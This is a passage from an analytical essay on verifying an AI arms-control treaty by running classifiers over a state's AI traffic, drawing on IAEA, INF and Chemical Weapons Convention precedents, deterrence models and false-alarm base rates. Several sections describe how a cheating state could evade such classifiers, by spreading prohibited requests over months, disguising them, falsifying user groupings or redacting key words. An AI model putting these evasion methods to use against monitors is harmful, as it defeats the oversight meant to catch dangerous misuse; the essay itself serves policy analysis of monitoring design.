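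Replacing the classifier helps if the new version has different blind spots. Suppose the state has a 30 per cent chance of evading each version, and the verifier runs four versions in turn on the same stored traffic. If their blind spots were independent, the state would have a 0.8 per cent chance of evading all four. But if training on the same rules gave them similar blind spots, and a method that evaded one version had an 80 per cent chance of evading the next, the state's chance of evading all four would be about 15 per cent. The verifier would therefore gain more from a second classifier, built by a different team with different training data, than from frequent updates of the first. A slower model that reasons about a small sample of unflagged exchanges could also reveal a method that the fast classifier always misses.

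### When one flag is not proof

*Trusting What You Cannot See* assumes that a single detection permanently destroys trust, which makes even light checking a strong deterrent. This is plausible for a company whose customers can leave, but rival states have little trust to lose, and a government may stay in a treaty after a violation because the alternative is an arms race. A classifier's flag is also weaker evidence than a mismatch between a company's numbers and its commitments, because anyone can repeat that comparison, while a flag on an exchange is a judgement about what the exchange was for.

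An accused state could also blame technical faults. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that apparently random variation in AI outputs can create plausible deniability. Reproducing the outputs exactly would remove this excuse and settle whether an exchange took place, though people could still disagree about its purpose.

Even an undisputed violation may be minor. Ifft, in a working paper for Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, points out that commanders in the field sometimes break a treaty because they don't know its details. A more serious violation may defeat the treaty's purpose, which would make it a *material breach* under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A government whose AI produced one prohibited answer could blame an ignorant contractor or a curious student. That excuse would be hard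 to disprove, and might well be true in a country that sends 17 billion requests a day.

If other governments needed to see several violations before they were convinced, a state could commit more of them before being caught. In the table's second row, 10,000 prohibited requests produce five flags on average. The chance of at least one flag is 99.3 per cent, but the chance of at least three is 88 per cent, and of at least ten only 3 per cent. The state would have to make about 31,000 prohibited requests to have a 95 per cent chance of at least ten flags, compared with 6,000 for at least one. The number of flags needed would vary between categories. One exchange containing a complete procedure for making a nerve agent could be enough to convince most governments, whereas one containing an exploit for a known software flaw would prove very little.

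### How arms control decides what is enough

Woolf (2011) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that no treaty is completely verifiable. In the 1970s the United States considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lax, because the Soviet Union might commit smaller violations that posed no military danger but still did political harm. It introduced the standard of *effective verification*, which also covered violations that called for a political response.

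In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the Reagan administration, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States seeing some sign of it. He credited the treaty's clear text as well as its inspections.

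The IAEA puts numbers on a similar standard. It defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. This ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. These two figures determine how large a diversion inspectors must be able to find and how soon they must find it.

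Inspectors then calculate how many items to check. If a store holds N items and a state would have to falsify D of them to divert a significant quantity, the sample size is

N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each, so D is 8. A 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one falsified container requires a sample of 251. The IAEA's common levels also include 50 per cent, which requires 83 containers, and 20 per cent, which requires 28. But if each container held 8 kilograms, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 900 of the 1,000 for the same 90 per cent. Sampling fails here for the same reason that it fails against a violation that takes a single request.

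An AI treaty could define a significant quantity of requests for each prohibited category. Nobody has measured one, but the states could ask teams of experts to attempt a simulated project with an AI model and count the prohibited requests they needed. A "conversion time" would run from the first useful answer to the point where the other side could no longer respond. It might be months for biological weapons and days for a cyberattack. Only requests made early enough for the verifier to act would count towards n. Examining traffic in the sealed room several weeks later could reveal evidence of a cyberattack but couldn't help to stop it.

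Daley makes the same point about training runs, where a violation found after the state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Late discovery can still deter cheating, but only through the punishment that follows.

The nuclear rules also cover slow cheating. The IAEA distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. A state may also hide a diversion within the normal uncertainty of the plant's measurements. An AI user could similarly spread prohibited requests over many months, so that the extra flags each day fell within normal variation. A yearly total would help reveal this, but it would arrive late.

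The IAEA generally accepts a small probability of a false alarm, such as 1 per cent per test. At that rate, a daily verdict would be a false "non-compliant" three or four times a year, and a monthly verdict about once in eight years.

These standards leave room for political argument. Daley recounts that during the debate over a nuclear test ban, experts knew that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban used the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and the consequences of being caught. Opponents and supporters of an AI treaty would have the same dispute about a classifier, since nobody could prove that it had no undiscovered blind spots. According to the foreword to Krass's 1985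 book on verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable.

### What it takes to deter a state

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell describe a *covert adversary*, who may break any rule but cheats only when the risk of getting caught seems acceptable. They place this adversary between one who follows the rules while snooping and one who cheats regardless of the consequences, and suggest that it describes many commercial and diplomatic settings. In their model, the honest party catches any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, the *deterrence factor*. In one method, one participant prepares two scrambled versions of a calculation and the other opens one at random, which gives an ε of one half. If there are ten versions and nine are opened, ε is nine tenths.

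This guarantee doesn't prevent successful cheating. If ε is one half, a participant who takes the risk may succeed half the time. Deterrence works only if the participant prefers not to try. For a state that gains G by cheating and loses P if the verifier catches it, a detection probability d is high enough if

d × P > G

If the penalty for being caught, P, is four times the gain from cheating, G, the probability of detection, d, must exceed 25 per cent to deter a state. If the verifier detects the violation early enough to cancel the gain, the state keeps G only when it escapes detection, so the condition becomes d × P > (1 − d) × G and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. If P is no larger than G and the state keeps its gain even when caught, no classifier can deter it, however sensitive.

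Aumann and Lindell also require that the honest party never accuse an innocent one, a condition that a treaty classifier can't meet. If the verifier punishes a compliant state with probability f, that state has less to lose by cheating, and the condition becomes

(d − f) × P > G

Suppose again that P is four times G. A system that catches 60 per cent of cheats but also punishes 40 per cent of compliant states doesn't deter cheating, because the difference is 20 percentage points and deterrence requires more than 25. A system that catches only 30 per cent would deter cheating if it almost never punished a compliant state, because the difference would be close to 30 points. Lowering the classifier's threshold can therefore weaken deterrence even though it catches more violations, unless the follow-up inspection clears compliant states that were wrongly flagged.

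A state also has to believe that the checks will continue. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that models a contest between an inspector with limited resources and someone who may manipulate the evidence. The field grew out of arms control work in the 1960s. Suppose a verifier decides each month whether to pay for a check. If the other state always complied, the verifier would be tempted to skip the check and save the money, which would then tempt the other state to cheat. In the usual solution, both sides act at random and some cheating occurs.

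One solution is *inspector leadership*, in which the inspector publicly commits to a strategy. If the announced rate of checking makes cheating slightly unprofitable, the other state does best by complying. A treaty could require the rate to be built into the equipment, so that both states would know what share of traffic the classifier checks but could not predict which exchanges it would choose. The verifier could not disclose as much about how well the classifier detects particular methods of cheating, because this would show the inspected state which methods to use. It could instead publish the classifier's average sensitivity in third-party tests. A state that had found a blind spot would ignore the average, but one that only suspected a blind spot would risk being caught if it tried to exploit it.

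Evasion also has drawbacks that help deter cheating. Woolf notes that concealment makes a violation more expensive and can reduce a country's confidence in the weapons it hides. A state that disguised its requests might also get worse answers, unless it retrained the model.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how likely detection must be to deter a secret advance during a US-Chinese pause in frontier AI development. In the main example, a probability of about 32 per cent is enough if detection comes while the other country can still respond. At that probability, a country that tried anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. A government might accept those odds if it trusted its rival to calculate as the model assumes. One that feared its rival's leader was reckless, or believed that a lead in AI would be decisive, would want much better odds and have to pay for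 more monitoring.

The required level of detection also rises over time in Gan's model. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. Both countries can afford enough monitoring until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates are illustrative because they depend on invented payoffs and an assumed pace of AI progress. But they suggest that a treaty restricting AI research should review its detection targets regularly, because a classifier that deterred cheating in the first year might not in the third.

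At the other extreme, a state that would gain nothing by cheating doesn't need to be deterred. Woolf quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who saw no need for detailed verification in the 2002 Moscow Treaty because neither side had an interest in evading it.

### A separate threshold for each category

The gain and harm from cheating vary too much between categories for one threshold to suit them all. The IAEA already sets stricter requirements for more dangerous materials, with a significant quantity of 8 kilograms for plutonium and 20 tonnes for thorium. A treaty could likewise set a threshold for each category by weighing the harm from missed violations against the harm from false alarms.

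This example uses invented figures to compare two settings for a classifier on the reference fleet. The more sensitive setting catches 50 per cent of prohibited requests and wrongly flags one permitted exchange in a million. The less sensitive setting catches 5 per cent and wrongly flags one in 100 million. Each false flag costs $100 in staff time and exposed information. A catastrophic violation, such as help with a biological weapon, would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a given year. A minor violation, such as a covert propaganda campaign, would do $1 billion of damage and has a 10 per cent chance. Either kind of violation takes ten requests.

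| | Sensitive setting | Quiet setting |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per year | 6.2 million | 62,000 |
| Cost of false flags | $620 million | $6 million |
| Chance of missing all ten requests | 0.1% | 60% |
| Expected damage from missed catastrophic violations | $10 million | $6 billion |
| Expected damage from missed minor violations | $0.1 million | $60 million |
| Total cost, catastrophic category | $630 million | $6 billion |
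| Total cost, minor category | $620 million | $66 million |

The quiet setting costs nearly ten times as much as the sensitive one for catastrophic violations, but the sensitive setting costs more than nine times as much as the quiet one for minor violations. The calculation assumes that detection always prevents the damage and that the classifier has no blind spots. It also leaves out deterrence, which would favour whichever setting makes detection likely enough to discourage an attempt. The quiet setting's 40 per cent chance of detection might already be enough to deter a minor violation.

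The comparison does not hold for catastrophic violations that take only one request. Flagging an exchange is worthwhile if the probability that it is a violation, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the cost of a false flag. If a violation would do $1 trillion of damage and a false flag costs $100, the verifier should flag any exchange with more than about a one in 10 billion chance of being a violation. No classifier can estimate such small probabilities, and trying to would mean flagging a large share of ordinary biology exchanges. Blocking the answer, or keeping the capability out of the models, would be safer in these cases than relying on catching the state afterwards.

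The two states would also disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. A false alarm mostly harms the inspected state, because it exposes that state's secrets, while a miss mostly harms the verifier. A reciprocal treaty reduces this conflict, since each state inspects the other and is itself inspected under the threshold it demands. Some conflict would remain, because a country with a large vaccine industry and many biodefence laboratories would suffer more false alarms than its rival under the same rule, and would probably argue for a higher threshold in biology.

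## What happens after a non-compliant verdict?

A classifier with the 0.05 per cent flag rate of Anthropic's final system would raise 8.5 million false flags a day on the reference fleet, or about 100 a second. If the inspected state also made 1,000 prohibited requests and the classifier caught half of them, only about one flag in 17,000 would be correct, so a government that protested over every flag would almost always be accusing its rival wrongly.

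The cause is the low *base rate*, the share of all exchanges that are violations. If s is the classifier's sensitivity, f its false positive rate and π the base rate, the chance that a flag is real is

sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

Here π is about 6 in 100 million. Even a classifier that caught every violation would raise the chance that a flag is real to only one in 8,500. For half of the flags to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 34 million.

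The false flags would also fall mostly on specialists. Those using a national fleet would include the people whose work the state most wants to keep secret. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues later improved, wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the questions in one chemistry test and 26 per cent in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer false flags.

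### From a flag to an accusation

Programs would have to clear nearly all the flags without human review. The table outlines one way to do this, with invented figures.

| Step | What remains | Who sees the exchanges | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 8.5 million flags a day | Nobody | Nothing |
| Second, stronger classifier | 8,950 flags a day | Nobody | Nothing |
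| Joint review of related flags | 50 cases a day | Nobody | Nothing |
| Review in the sealed room | 5 cases a day | Only computers, including the inspected state's own | Which cases to pursue, about 160 bits a day |
| Multinational committee | 18 cases a year | Committee members | The findings, and anything that members give away |
| Formal accusation | Cases that a government chooses to raise | Other governments, in part | Whatever the evidence discloses |

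The verifier learns nothing from the first three steps only if they run inside the data centre and send no reports.

The second row assumes that the stronger classifier keeps 90 per cent of the real flags and clears 999 out of 1,000 false ones. It could be a slow model that reasons about each exchange. It would occupy about 850 chips at the 8.6 seconds per check that Duddu and He measured. The clearance rate is optimistic, because every false flag that reaches this model is an exchange that another classifier has already wrongly flagged.

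Each extra step also misses some real violations. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives the example of ten classifiers in sequence that each pass 95 per cent of true cases and 52 per cent of false ones. Together they pass only 0.14 per cent of the false cases but lose 40 per cent of the true ones. Such losses would matter most for violations that take only one or two requests.

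Joint review means reading related flags together, as Anthropic did when it cleared the conversations about nuclear news. It can also strengthen a case, since ten requests that look routine separately may together describe a weapon. The reviewing program would need to know which exchanges belong to the same user or project. The inspected state would supply that information, and could falsify it to prevent a project's flags from being reviewed together.

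In the sealed room, computers from both states would judge the exchange again. The inspected state would learn which of its requests looked suspicious, so a cheating state could stop before anyone investigated. If the result was still unclear, the states could let the computers release more than a yes or no. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some users' data. They suggest involving people gradually, beginning with the inspected state's own employees who already work with the material. The verifier would have little reason to believe these employees, but a government that wanted them to lie would have to tell more people its secret, and any of them might reveal it.

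The committee's members would be the first outsiders to read the text. Air-gapped computers would keep them from sending files out, but not from remembering what they read. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires both the accusing and the accused state to approve the inspectors. It also requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. That rule may suit a treaty about counting chips, but it could not work for a committee that read flagged exchanges, because every secret the committee saw would go to the rival.

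Recruiting the committee would also be hard. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) estimates that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A member who left for one of those companies would take with them the secrets they had learned on the committee.

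### Why an innocent state might refuse

Without the committee's check, the verifier could only believe every flag or ignore them all. But a flagged exchange may contain a lawful secret, which helps explain why Scher and Thiergart expected the check to be politically difficult. Suppose a biodefence laboratory asks a model how a pathogen might evade the country's new vaccine. The treaty permits the question, but the answer describes a weakness in the country's defences. The government would have good reason to withhold that answer, but so would a government whose laboratory was designing a weapon.

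A refusal would therefore be suspicious but not conclusive. Suppose that 5 per cent of the cases that reach the committee are real violations, that a guilty state always refuses to show the exchange, and that an innocent state refuses one time in ten. About a third of refusals would come from guilty states. A verifier could hardly ignore that share, but it is too small to justify an accusation. Treating refusal as guilt would punish states for keeping lawful secrets, but every cheat would refuse if the treaty accepted refusals.

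The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with the same conflict through *managed access*, in which the inspected state negotiates what inspectors may see. This applies to *challenge inspections*, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, says the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, or limit inspectors to a share of the buildings, which they choose at random. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method and may not keep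 material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Most of these rules have an equivalent for AI. The biodefence laboratory could black out the names of the vaccine and the strain, and the committee could report only whether the rest contained prohibited help. One member could read the most sensitive passage alone. A cheating state could black out the words that made the request prohibited, so a program in the sealed room could compare the redacted version with the original and confirm that each redaction hid only the kind of detail the state claimed.

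Chemical inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after entering a country before they get access to the site, which gives a laboratory time to do a lot of cleaning. AI inspectors would have one advantage over them, because a state couldn't secretly alter traffic it had already committed to.

Even for nuclear weapons, it is an open question whether such rules can satisfy both sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) asked whether challenge inspections could ever be both effective and acceptable in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, and suggested that states start working out managed access procedures straight away. Practice runs are possible. The OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, held a trial challenge inspection in the United States in 2001. Two states could rehearse an AI inspection on made-up exchanges without risking any secrets.

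### Cheating, a bug or a misjudgement

Even when the inspected state cooperates, it may be unclear whether a flag came from cheating, a technical fault or a misjudged edge case. The working draft that proposes the sealed room calls this the *attribution problem*. Deterrence weakens if a cheating state can pass off violations as malfunctions, but false alarms will soon destroy the treaty if the verifier treats every bug as deliberate. The draft cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

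The draft proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, that discloses more at each stage and always ends with a finding of either technical error or malice, but it leaves the procedure's design open. The goal seems realistic for technical faults. A flag caused by a flipped bit should disappear when another machine repeats the check, and if one classifier misjudged the text, a classifier from a different team may well disagree. But when both classifiers and the committee agree that a request was prohibited, no further computation will reveal whether the government ordered it, so some cases would have to end without a finding.

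The number of faults can be more informative than any single fault. Suppose tests before the treaty found an average of two innocent faults a month. If faults occur independently, a month with eight or more should happen about once in 75 years. A faulty software update could still cause eight at once, so the excess would justify an investigation but not an accusation.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could first ask for clarification, then check the suspicious site or organisation more intensively, for example by sampling more of its traffic. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they have a plant's whole stock measured again. Remeasuring is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to avoid ambiguity.

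In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the inspected state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, so stopping the reference fleet would waste nearly $10 million of chip time a day. It would also harm everyone who relied on the chips, and it would not stop any hidden data centre.

Partial penalties have also been suggested, so that a state can't commit a serious violation through a series of small, deniable ones. They would have to be mild, because innocent states would sometimes be penalized too.

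The OPCW has often neither excused a state nor accused it. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how it treated many failures to meet administrative requirements as "implementation deficiencies". At the end of 1999, members had still not submitted almost a third of the first declarations they owed, and the OPCW responded mainly with technical and legal help.

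When Russia and the United States were about to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on new schedules, progress reports and visits. The decision used the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble. An AI treaty could likewise give a state a deadline to repair a faulty tap or retrain its contractors. This approach worked for the chemical stockpiles because nobody disputed the facts and both states kept destroying their weapons. It would work less well against a state that denied the violation.

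### The inspection that nobody requested

Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with such denials. But according to Trapp, no state had ever requested one when new reports of chemical attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, and none did then. States seem to have feared the political risk, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure itself. The voting rules made a challenge inspection hard to block, since it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. For Syria, the council had gone further and ordered inspections of any suspect site that a member named, with no power to block them, but no member used that option.

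The OPCW instead sent fact-finding teams with Syria's consent. They could start work without a formal accusation, but their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept, which left them open to charges of bias. Members divided when a joint investigation with the United Nations began to name the Syrian armed forces as responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate, and the Executive Council could not agree on a response. In 2018 members voted to create a new investigation team. The team's 2020 finding against Syria led the secretariat to formally charge a member with using chemical weapons, for the first time according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

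The charge did not bring Syria into compliance. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the members' efforts failed for a decade, until a new Syrian government promised full cooperation in 2025. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

Inspections have gone more smoothly when a state invited them. Ukraine requested a visit from the OPCW in 2024 (Rozei (2024), *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*) and later asked it to investigate three incidents on the front line. The investigators found evidence of chemical weapons use (Rozei (2025), *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). But Ukraine was presenting itself as the victim. An accused state would have less reason to invite inspectors, although an innocent one might do so to clear its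 name.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and concluded that verification can't depend on one state being willing to accuse another. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator, and propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger these inspections automatically. Their argument is even stronger for a treaty between the United States and China, because the suspect would itself be a great power.

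A classifier could supply such a trigger, but only after the later steps of the ladder had removed almost all the false flags. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, while the first classifier would raise about 3 billion flags a year. A sensible compromise would be to request clarification automatically if a flag still stood after review in the sealed room, and let governments decide whether to accuse anyone. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

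The draft's inspection rules are weaker than those of the convention it is modelled on. The draft requires access within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's council has approved the inspection by consensus, so the accused state or a close ally could block it if either sat on the council. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, and that rule would suit a classifier better.

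A state could also obstruct inspections by not paying for them. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions. It might have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). A treaty with only two main funders would be even more vulnerable to missed payments, unless both paid several years in advance.

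If a violation is proved, other states still have to respond. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls this "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes". MIRI's draft lists extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and sanctions, and allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence. None of these would be easy to impose on the United States or China. The most credible penalty between them is probably that the other side would stop complying too, so the evidence would mainly have to convince the government deciding whether to leave the treaty.
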